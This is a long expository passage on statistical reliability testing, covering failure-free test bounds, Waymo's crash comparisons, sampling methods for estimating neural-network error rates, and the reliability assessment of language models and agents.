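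A more cautious reply is to predict safe operation only for a limited period ahead. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", developed by Bishop and colleagues, in which a company makes such predictions as it expands its fleet in stages. With the uniform prior, a fleet that has covered a million kilometres without a failure has a 50 percent chance of covering another million without one, but a 91 percent chance of covering another 100,000. Expanding in stages keeps the risk small while evidence accumulates, although the company still has to justify the first stage in some other way.

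### Automated driving: from 275 million miles to Waymo's record

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars in 2016. About 1.09 people were dying in traffic for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive

−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109

or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

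Prior evidence can reduce the test miles required, but only as long as nobody dies. Zhao and colleagues mention developers who aim for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that a car has reached that goal, the conservative formula requires 69 million miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, assuming Zhao and colleagues' example lower bound on the death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

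Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven nearly as far as Kalra and Paddock required. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says this is not enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even if Waymo had none, the data would fall just short of showing with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower.

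The company instead compares more common kinds of crash with police records from the same areas. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The reduction varies by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
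| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo reports a 95 percent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the 58 is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The same calculation for pedestrians gives 84 to 97 percent.

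#### An independent comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. In those years Waymo had to report even a scraped bumper to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't report much more serious crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each Waymo crash and kept the 64 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

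| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Waymo car hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
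| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. The study is therefore evidence that Waymo's cars have lower rates of crashes overall and of crashes with injuries, but it doesn't show whether they hit fewer pedestrians or cyclists. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but this is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too few to mean much.

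#### Criticisms of the comparisons

Both comparisons need assumptions about unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes and raises the human crash rate accordingly. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Teoh and colleagues avoid the correction but concede that their judgements about what people would report are subjective.

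The Waymo car was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the insurance institute's study. This makes injuries less likely, but it can't explain why Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, since airbags inflate in empty cars too.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for judging whether robotaxis make today's streets safer, but a company's cars could beat it and still drive worse than an attentive person. The driving conditions aren't identical either. Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but not for the time of day, and both studies leave out motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand.

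None of these objections seems large enough to explain a reduction of two-thirds or more, and the two studies reach similar conclusions by different methods. The results still can't support claims about driving in snow, other cities or other companies. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage data, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

### When a new version voids old evidence

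Waymo's figures combine crashes from every software release since the service began, so they suit a study of the service's effect on road safety but don't establish the reliability of the current release. To show at 95 percent confidence that one release has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need about 14 million miles with no such crash. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this would take several weeks at most. Doing the same for deaths would take about 275 million miles. Waymo does not rely on these comparisons to approve new releases. Before deploying a release, it uses a safety case to decide whether the release is safe enough.

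The strictest rule is that any change to the software voids all earlier tests. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) takes this view for aircraft and excludes models that continue to learn in flight, because they would soon be making decisions that nobody had verified. The rule makes sense for a neural network, where retraining can change the response to any image. However, it requires a carmaker that retrains its detector every month to restart its testing each time.

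Zhao and colleagues offer a less wasteful approach that uses partial knowledge of how the failure probabilities before and after a change are related. Suppose the old detector has handled 30,000 demands without a failure. With the uniform prior, the carmaker is then 95 percent confident that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose the engineers are also 90 percent confident that the retrained detector is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5 + 10, or 15 percent, so the carmaker can be at least 85 percent confident that the new detector also fails on at most 1 in 10,000. With that prior confidence, the conservative formula requires 1,344 failure-free tests of the new detector, instead of 2,995, to claim 1 in 1,000.

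The 90 percent figure is the weak point. Engineers usually retrain a detector because they expect it to improve, but it can get better on average while losing an ability the old one had. They can check for this by running both versions on the same recorded demands, which don't need labels. If the two versions make the same decision on 29,956 demands in a row, then with 95 percent confidence they differ on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and the new version's failure probability exceeds the old one's by at most 1 in 10,000.

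Recordings work less well for changes to the software that drives the car. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording doesn't show how the pedestrian and the car behind would have reacted. The carmaker then needs a simulation or new drives.

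## Getting a reliability estimate from fewer labelled tests

The carmaker can run its detector on 30,000 recorded braking situations overnight, but people then have to check whether the detector was right in each one. At 78 seconds each, the time it took to label one figure carefully in the KITTI pedestrian study, this comes to 650 hours. Some labels are much harder to get. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to test a network for classifying scans as malignant or benign on its own patients. The hospital can scan plenty of people, but finding out whether a scan shows a malignancy may take a biopsy.

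Testers can use fewer labels by choosing which demands to label, as long as they then correct the estimate for how they chose. This works best when unlabelled demands are plentiful. A camera that takes 20 images a second records 72,000 an hour, but the carmaker's whole fleet meets only about 1,000 braking situations a month, and people could label all of those in 22 hours. Labelling only some of the 1,000 can only approximate the result of labelling them all, however well the tester chooses.

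### Stratified sampling

Suppose 90 percent of demands come by day, when the detector fails on 0.1 percent of them, and 10 percent come at night, when it fails on 2 percent. Its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

The carmaker doesn't know these rates yet and can afford 3,000 labels. If it follows the profile, it labels 2,700 day situations and 300 night ones. It can then expect about three failures by day and six at night, so two-thirds of the failures come from the night situations, which get a tenth of the labels.

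Stratified sampling lets the tester choose a different split. The tester divides the demands into groups, called strata, and weights each stratum's failure rate by its share W of the profile, so the split doesn't bias the estimate. With 2,000 tests by day and 1,000 at night, the carmaker can expect 2 day failures and 20 night failures. The raw failure rate, 22/3,000 or 0.73 percent, is far too high, but the weighted rate is 0.9 × 2/2,000 + 0.1 × 20/1,000, which is again 0.29 percent.

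The extra night tests make the estimate more precise. If a stratum has failure rate p and gets n tests, it adds W² × p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the estimate. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the variance is smallest when each stratum's number of tests is proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p))

This is 0.028 for day and 0.014 for night, so a third of the tests should take place at night. The table shows the effect of other splits.

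| Share of tests at night | Variance compared with following the profile | Standard error with 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the profile) | 100% | 0.098 points |
| 33% | 63% | 0.078 points |
| 50% | 70% | 0.082 points |
| 67% | 95% | 0.095 points |
| 80% | 150% | 0.120 points |

Allocating a third of the tests to night conditions cuts the variance by 37 percent, so about 1,890 labels give the same precision as 3,000 allocated by the profile. The tester has to guess the failure rates to choose the split, but the guess can be rough, since allocating half the tests to night is nearly as good as allocating a third. Allocating far too many to night gives a worse estimate than following the profile, because the few remaining day tests have to represent 90 percent of use.

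Extra night tests also weaken a claim based on passing every test. After 3,000 tests in the profile's proportions without a failure, the carmaker can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If 2,000 of the tests are by day and 1,000 at night, a detector that fails on 0.15 percent of day demands and never at night has a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Its overall failure rate under the profile is 0.135 percent, so the carmaker can claim only a rate of at most about 1 in 740.

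### Importance sampling and its correcting weights

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual demands. The tester draws a demand x with a chosen probability q(x) instead of its probability P(x) under the profile, and counts each failure P(x)/q(x) times:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ F(x) × P(x)/q(x)

F(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the sum runs over the n tests. If the tester draws a situation twice as often as it occurs in use, each test of it counts half. On average q cancels, because a demand is drawn with probability q(x) and its weight has q(x) in the denominator. If a third of the tests take place at night, each night failure counts as 0.1/(1/3) = 0.3 failures and each day failure as 0.9/(2/3) = 1.35. The 2 day failures and 20 night failures then add up to 8.7, and dividing by the 3,000 tests gives 0.29 percent.

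The tester can choose q using anything that hints at a failure, such as low confidence from the detector. When the hint is wrong, the weights can make a single failure change the estimate a lot. Suppose the tester samples high-confidence images at a twentieth of their normal rate. If the detector is wrong on one of them, that failure counts 20 times, which adds ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate in a set of 200 tests. If q is zero for some kind of situation, the estimate leaves out any failures there.

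A simple safeguard is to draw some of the tests from the profile. If one test in five comes from the profile, q(x) is at least P(x)/5 for every demand x, so no failure can have a weight greater than five.

### Estimating a network's accuracy from 200 labels

Between 2019 and 2024, two groups tried these methods on neural networks. Li and colleagues started by dividing the images into three strata according to the network's confidence. They gave 20 percent of the labels to the 80 percent of images on which the network was most confident, 40 percent to the next 10 percent of images, and 40 percent to the least confident 10 percent. For three networks that read handwritten digits, this cut the variance of the estimate to between 20 and 38 percent of what random sampling gives.

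They then retrained a network on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0. It now made many mistakes with full confidence, and the variance rose to about three or four times that of random sampling. The arithmetic explains why. If mistakes are as common among confident answers as among doubtful ones, this split of the labels multiplies the variance by

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

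A tester usually wants to check a network in new conditions because it may perform badly there, but its confidence is also least trustworthy in those conditions.

Li and colleagues therefore looked for a better guide than confidence. If H is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, and Z is something the tester can observe without a label, the variance of H splits into two parts:

Var(H) = average of Var(H given Z) + Var(average of H given Z)

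A sample with the same distribution of Z as the whole pool removes the second part. In the day and night example, Z is the time of day and the second part is only about 1 percent of the total, so matching the profile's proportions takes almost as many labels as random sampling. For matching to help much, Z has to predict mistakes much better than the time of day does. Li and colleagues used as Z the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes its answer. Their algorithm starts with 30 random images and adds five at a time. At each step, it tries 300 random groups of five and keeps the one that brings the distribution of the sample's outputs closest to that of the whole pool.

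Twenty experiments tested the method on digits, road images and everyday photographs, mostly with 35 to 180 labels. The variance of its estimates was 38 to 71 percent of the variance under random sampling, so it needed about half as many labels for the same precision. With 180 labels on ImageNet, the standard error was a little over two percentage points, while random sampling would have given more than three.

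Li and colleagues' argument that the resulting estimate is unbiased requires the sample to reproduce the distribution of Z exactly. A few dozen images can't do that for a layer with many neurons, and the algorithm matches the distribution only one neuron at a time. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested the method on five networks with 200 labels each and found it clearly more precise than random sampling on only one of them.

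Their own method, DeepEST, is designed to find failures. Four times out of five, it is more likely to pick images that the network seems likely to get wrong, and otherwise it draws at random. Importance weights then correct the estimate for this uneven sampling. One version selects images using the network's confidence, and another combines confidence with a measure of how much the image differs from the training data. The table gives averages over 30 runs with 200 labels. The error columns show the mean squared error divided by that of random sampling, so values below 1 are better than random sampling.

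| Network and images | True accuracy | Failures found by random sampling | Failures found using confidence | Error using confidence | Failures found using both | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, digits | 99.05% | 2 | 45 | 1.2 | 12 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, digits | 98.68% | 3 | 65 | 1.6 | 24 | 0.06 |
| CN12, photographs in 10 classes | 80.66% | 38 | 106 | 1.6 | 71 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, photographs in 10 classes | 93.59% | 13 | 85 | 7.2 | 25 | 2.0 |
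| VGG16, photographs in 100 classes | 70.48% | 57 | 131 | 3.3 | 109 | 1.5 |

Guerriero and colleagues claim to find 5 to 30 times as many failures as other methods. The confidence version found between 2.3 and 23.5 times as many as random sampling. It also gave a worse estimate on all five networks, although with 30 runs a ratio below about 2 could be due to chance. The combined version found fewer failures but estimated accuracy much better on the first three networks. The confidence version would suit a developer who wants mistakes to learn from, but not the carmaker, which needs a failure rate.

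*DeepSample*, by the same researchers (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), compares eight methods on 11 networks, using between 50 and 800 labels, in 33,000 runs. It reports that stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, plain random sampling in 12, and DeepEST in none. The stratified method divides the images into ten groups with similar confidence, or similar values of another such measure, and applies Neyman's rule to the spread of that measure because the spread of failures is unknown. Overall, six of the eight methods gave about equally good estimates. One of the other two, which used confidence both to form groups and to choose between them, occasionally gave very inaccurate estimates when the network made a confident mistake.

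This is reassuring for stratified sampling, but these networks were small and made many mistakes. Even the best classifier in DeepSample was wrong on about 5 percent of images. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a random sample of 200 labelled tests has an 82 percent chance of containing no failures, and the studies don't show how well the methods work at rates that low.

### Choosing each test with a second model

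Much of the recent work goes under the name of active testing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual version, in which a second model, called the surrogate, predicts the right answers and so where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The tester uses it to choose the next input to label and can retrain it on the new label. Each label removes an input from the pool and may change the probabilities for the rest, so the ordinary importance weights no longer fit. Farquhar and colleagues worked out suitable ones in 2021. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N, the weight is

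1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the tester chose that input from those left. If all the remaining inputs were equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

Repeatedly retraining the surrogate takes a lot of computing, as *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) points out. The experiments in *ProEval* (2026) include simpler surrogates that learn from the test results of 11 models. A carmaker could similarly use the failures of older detectors to decide which situations to label for a new one. Stratified sampling is also still used. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts Neyman's rule to language models, with 100 labels for each benchmark.

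### Supplementing labels with predictions

A second model can also provisionally label the demands that people don't label. Suppose the carmaker has 100,000 recorded situations and uses a larger model, too slow to run in a car, to check whether the detector failed in each one. The detector actually failed in 290. The larger model reports 300 failures, of which 240 are real, so it misses 50 and raises 60 false alarms.

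The carmaker could treat these verdicts as labels, but then the larger model's mistakes would go straight into the estimate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the predictions only to reduce the variance. In the simplest case, where the tester chooses labels at random, their estimate is the average over the labelled situations of

F − λ × (G − Ḡ)

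where F is 1 if the detector really failed, G is 1 if the larger model says it did, and Ḡ is the average of G over the whole pool. The correction averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even if the larger model is poor.

With λ = 1, the method corrects the larger model's failure rate for the mistakes that people find. If the carmaker labels 10,000 situations, it can expect the larger model to miss 5 failures and raise 6 false alarms among them. The estimate is then 0.30 percent plus 5/10,000 minus 6/10,000, or 0.29 percent. Its variance is 62 percent lower than with the labels alone, so 10,000 labels used this way give the same precision as about 26,000 labels alone.

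The best choice of λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Here ρ is about 0.81 and the best λ is about 0.8, which would reduce the variance by 66 percent, compared with 62 percent for λ = 1. If the larger model fails on the same inputs as the detector, ρ is close to zero. The predictions then do little to reduce the variance, and setting λ = 1 makes the estimate less precise. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues recommend λ = 1 when the correlation is above about one half, and λ = ½ as a more cautious setting.

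The detector can't serve as its own larger model, because the two sets of outputs would always match. Its confidence scores can be used instead, with G set to the chance of a mistake that they imply. The estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated, and its variance falls as long as low scores tend to go with mistakes.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine the correction with active testing, choosing inputs for which they expect the corrected value to be large. On image classification and prediction from tables of data, their method beat earlier ones, and its confidence intervals were narrower and became trustworthy with fewer labels. However, the intervals rely on the estimate following a bell curve, which requires a fair number of labelled failures or prediction errors. If the carmaker labels 200 situations and finds no failures or false alarms, the usual formula with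 λ = 1 gives an interval of zero width.

### A reliability model built from small cells

A label can also cover more than one test. If an image shows a pedestrian, so does the same image with a little noise added, so a tester can run the detector on thousands of noisy copies without labelling them. The detector's local robustness around that image is the share of copies on which it gives the same answer. A classifier that gives every image the same answer would have perfect local robustness, so Zhao and colleagues count only copies that get the correct answer. They use this measure to get the failure rates in their cell-based method, which they tried on the Siemens problem of classifying points in a square. For each of the 62,500 cells, the method multiplies the cell's probability P, estimated from the density of the recorded points, by the classifier's failure rate λ in that cell. It then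 adds up these products to get the estimated failure probability.

To find λ for a cell, the researchers need to know the cell's correct label. They assume that each cell has only one, because the cells are narrower than the smallest recorded gap between points with different labels. They take the correct label from the labelled points in the cell or, if there are none, from the classifier's majority answer. They then run the classifier on random points inside the cell and take the share of wrong answers as λ. If a cell contains points with different labels, they count the whole cell as a failure.

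Both P and λ are estimates, so the sum has a variance as well:

Σ (λ² × Var(P) + P² × Var(λ) + Var(P) × Var(λ))

The estimated failure probability was 0.49 percent. It would have been 0.30 percent if every cell were equally likely, but the points are densest near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also give a 97.5 percent upper bound barely above 0.49 percent, but they seem to have added 1.96 times the variance to the estimate instead of 1.96 times the standard deviation. Their own formula gives a bound of about 0.9 percent.

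On ordinary test points, the same classifier was wrong 1.8 percent of the time, nearly four times the estimate. On another artificial dataset, the test error was 8 percent and the estimate was 0.83 percent. The method assumes the data comes from the profile. If it does, the test error measures the same failure probability as the estimate, so the two figures should roughly agree.

The rule for empty cells is a likely cause. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer is wrong too, and the cell gets a perfect score. The density estimate may also contribute, because it spreads each recorded point over a bump with a width setting of 0.2, or 50 cells, which moves probability away from the crowded boundary. With bumps this wide, neighbouring cells get their probabilities from almost the same points, so their errors are correlated. The variance formula treats those errors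 as independent, so even the corrected bound is probably too low.

### From points in a square to images

Camera images have too many dimensions to divide into a grid of cells. Dong and colleagues instead train a network to compress each image into a few numbers (eight for handwritten digits, 16 for small photographs) and estimate the profile's density from those numbers. They then measure local robustness around a random sample of the images.

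Wrong answers close to a well-recognised image can be so rare that adding random noise to the image would almost never produce one. Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which searches for failures in stages. Each stage keeps the tenth of the noisy copies that are closest to being misclassified and generates new copies like them, so estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes about six stages. For one digit, the method gave a failure rate of about 6 in 10¹⁹. Such estimates don't hold for real disturbances that differ from the uniform noise the method assumes, such as a smear on the lens.

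The results depend heavily on choices like these. The 2021 version of the method estimated a failure probability of 3.65 percent for a digit classifier whose test error was 2.35 percent. For a classifier with the same training and test errors, the revised version gave 0.047 percent, about 77 times lower.

One reason may be that the revised formula uses the profile twice. If the recorded images come from the profile, a random sample of them already contains common scenes more often than rare ones, so a plain average would be correct, but Dong and colleagues also weight each image by its estimated density. If day scenes in the day and night example were nine times as dense as night scenes, they would count 81 times as much in total, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.12 percent instead of 0.29 percent.

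The estimates for photographs depend heavily on the assumed noise. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made the classifier worse on ordinary images but much better on noisy ones.

| Photograph classifier | Errors on ordinary test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

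The first classifier is about twice as reliable as the second by test error, but three times less reliable by the cell-based estimate. A carmaker choosing between them would need to know how often its cameras produce that kind of noise, which neither column shows.

The assumption that differently labelled images always lie some minimum distance apart is also doubtful for pedestrian detection. When somebody steps out from behind a van, the correct label changes from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" partway through a smooth sequence of images. The faster the camera, the more alike the images just before and after the change will be. Dong and colleagues concede that the distance is hard to estimate and suggest revising it as new data arrives.

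### The underwater and ground vehicle studies

Dong and colleagues applied the revised method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. The researchers first used a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into an accident, to trace how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. They then compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image into eight numbers and estimated the probability of misclassification. Adversarial training lowered this estimate, but the detector's average precision on test images also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

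The ground vehicle was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its detector's average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable.

In both studies, the estimates stabilized as the researchers sampled more images, but an estimate can stabilize at a wrong value. The estimates cover only which object the detector reports, not where it places the object or how quickly it detects it. The stated uncertainty reflects only the choice of images, because Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the density and robustness estimates are small enough to ignore.

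They compared their method with a simpler one only once, on a decision tree that helps doctors judge how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The result agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples. That model has 11 inputs, whereas each image from the underwater vehicle has almost 200,000 pixel values.

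## Operational testing of language models and agents

Testers can still draw demands for a language model from an operational profile, judge the outcomes and calculate a bound on the failure probability, but each step is harder than it is for an automatic emergency braking system. The braking system does one job, and its maker can list most of the conditions that affect it, such as light, weather and speed. A language model may translate a letter, repair a program and explain an electricity bill within a few minutes.

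### What counts as one demand

For the brake, one demand is one braking situation. For a chatbot, it could be one reply or a whole conversation, and the choice affects the result. If each reply has a 0.5 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a conversation of ten replies is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 0.049

or 4.9 percent. Zhao accepts single replies as demands for a narrow service, but would count a billing dispute as one demand however many turns it takes. The tester then has to define when the conversation ends and whether passing the customer to a human counts as a success.

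Replies within a conversation aren't independent either. A chatbot that misreads a customer's tariff in its second reply will probably repeat the mistake in the next eight. Separate conversations can also fail together, for example when the service retrieves the same outdated document for every customer. Testers therefore have to correct for this dependence, as they do with braking situations from the same junction. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, tests that always start with an empty memory will miss some of its failures.

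Outcomes also vary in severity, from an awkward phrase to advice that costs the customer money. Zhao cites a 2024 study of three model families that separated correct, evasive and wrong answers. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often. Whether they are more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

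The service can also change without the customer doing anything. Its behaviour depends on the model, the provider's hidden instructions, the documents it retrieves, the filters, and the rules that route each request to a model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while preparing a test. Before they could evaluate the model, Google retired it and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a business that had tested 3.5 Flash would have been using a different model.

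### Reliability for a particular group of users

Zhao argues that a model's reliability depends on which group of users it serves. The emergency brake had different failure rates for the average driver and for a nurse on night shifts. Users of a language model differ much more in what they ask, and they may also disagree about what counts as a failure. A company therefore can't use a public benchmark score to determine how often the model will fail its own customers, unless it can relate the benchmark's questions to the ones those customers ask.

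His example is an assistant that reads a customer's account summary, answers billing questions and can recommend passing the case to a human, but can't change the account. The company would accept a version only if the 95 percent upper bound on its probability of a severe failure per billing conversation is below 2.5 percent. Severe failures include giving materially wrong advice, revealing private account details, and telling the customer that a problem is solved when it isn't. The 2.5 percent threshold is hypothetical, not a recommendation.

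In Zhao's illustration, testers estimate a severe failure rate of 1.8 percent with an upper bound of 2.9 percent. The company rejects the assistant because the tests don't show that the true rate is below 2.5 percent, though it may be. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. To bring the bound below 2.5 percent, the company would need about 1,400 conversations if failures continued at the same rate, or 119 if there were no failures at all.

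Few companies can judge 1,400 conversations for every small group of customers. Zhao suggests using results for one group to inform estimates for similar groups, and he has helped develop a similar method for types of task.

### HIP-LLM and the mix of tasks

The method is HIP-LLM, short for Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, if the tasks come independently from a given operational profile. With a success rate of p per task, this is

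R(n) = pⁿ

For a single task, it is 1 minus the probability of failure on demand.

HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Each subdomain has its own success rate θ. p is the average of the subdomain rates weighted by the profile, as with the brake's day and night failure rates.

HIP-LLM gives subdomains in the same domain a shared prior with two unknowns, the domain's average success rate and how closely the subdomains cluster around it. If testers have only a few results for data science, its estimated success rate moves towards the results for basic Python, another coding subdomain. Coding results don't affect the estimates for reasoning, because HIP-LLM treats domains as independent. This assumption is convenient but debatable, since an update that makes a model worse at following instructions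 could harm its performance in both domains.

The assessor gives ranges for the numbers that define the prior, and the method reports the range of conclusions they allow. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads in 3 of 10 tosses. One standard prior amounts to adding two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, which gives an estimate of 5/14, or 0.36. An assessor who will say only that each number lies between one and three gets anything from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

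The mix of tasks can matter more than the prior. The researchers tested four models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice reading questions from high-school English exams. The last two columns of the table apply two invented mixes to the scores of two of these models.

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H |
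|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o has about a 17 percent chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly with the first mix, and less than a 1 percent chance with the second. Sonnet 4.5's chance changes much less because it does almost equally well on both sets. A user who asked only yes-or-no questions would find GPT-4o slightly better, while most other users would prefer Sonnet.

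GPT-4o's score of 55.2 percent may be an error. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82 percent on the same questions, and GPT-4o ranks second of the four models on RACE-H in the paper's discussion but last in its table. Even if the score is wrong, the mix would have the same effect on any model with such uneven results.

The researchers had no records of real use, so they weighted tasks by dataset size. They also simulated the effect of wrong weights, using a system with a true success rate of 58.6 percent. With 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain and weights based on dataset size, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.1 to 57.5 percent, all below the true value. Ranges for the prior account for uncertainty about the model's ability, but not for errors in the operational profile.

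### Consistency on simple questions

HIP-LLM's pⁿ assumes that each task is drawn independently from the profile. But users also repeat requests or reword them slightly, and Kelly and colleagues at Google measured how often models answer all the versions correctly. Their test has 544 questions in 136 families of four similar questions. One question is how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would be right all 16 times if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

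| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The first five, which are the best of the 18, score 96 to 98 percent on one try but average 86 percent when all 16 answers must be right.

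GPT-6.2 Astra tends to fail on the same questions every time. It answers a question correctly 97.8 percent of the time on a single try, and four times in a row 97.5 percent of the time. If its mistakes were independent and spread evenly over all its answers, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶), and it does much better than that. Testers would therefore learn little by repeating questions to this model and should use new ones instead. Other models are less predictable. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

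Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models used for selection had got wrong, so these percentages aren't failure rates in ordinary use. The questions are also not quite as easy as the title suggests. Individual people answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, although they had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad.

The results also depend on the user, the settings, and the definition of failure. A user who never uploads a picture would see far fewer wrong answers, because mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73 percent of them. With less time to reason, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 right answers fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 percent of the time, and its score would rise from 63.0 to 67.4 percent if refusals counted as correct.

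### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. It can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by refunding a customer without checking who they are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

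| Group | What the tester does | What the measures capture |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs the same task several times | Whether the outcome, the actions, their order and the cost stay the same |
| Robustness | Rewords the task, changes data formats or makes tools fail | How much of its original accuracy the agent keeps |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is | Whether its confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds |
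| Safety | Has a language model look for broken rules | How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do |

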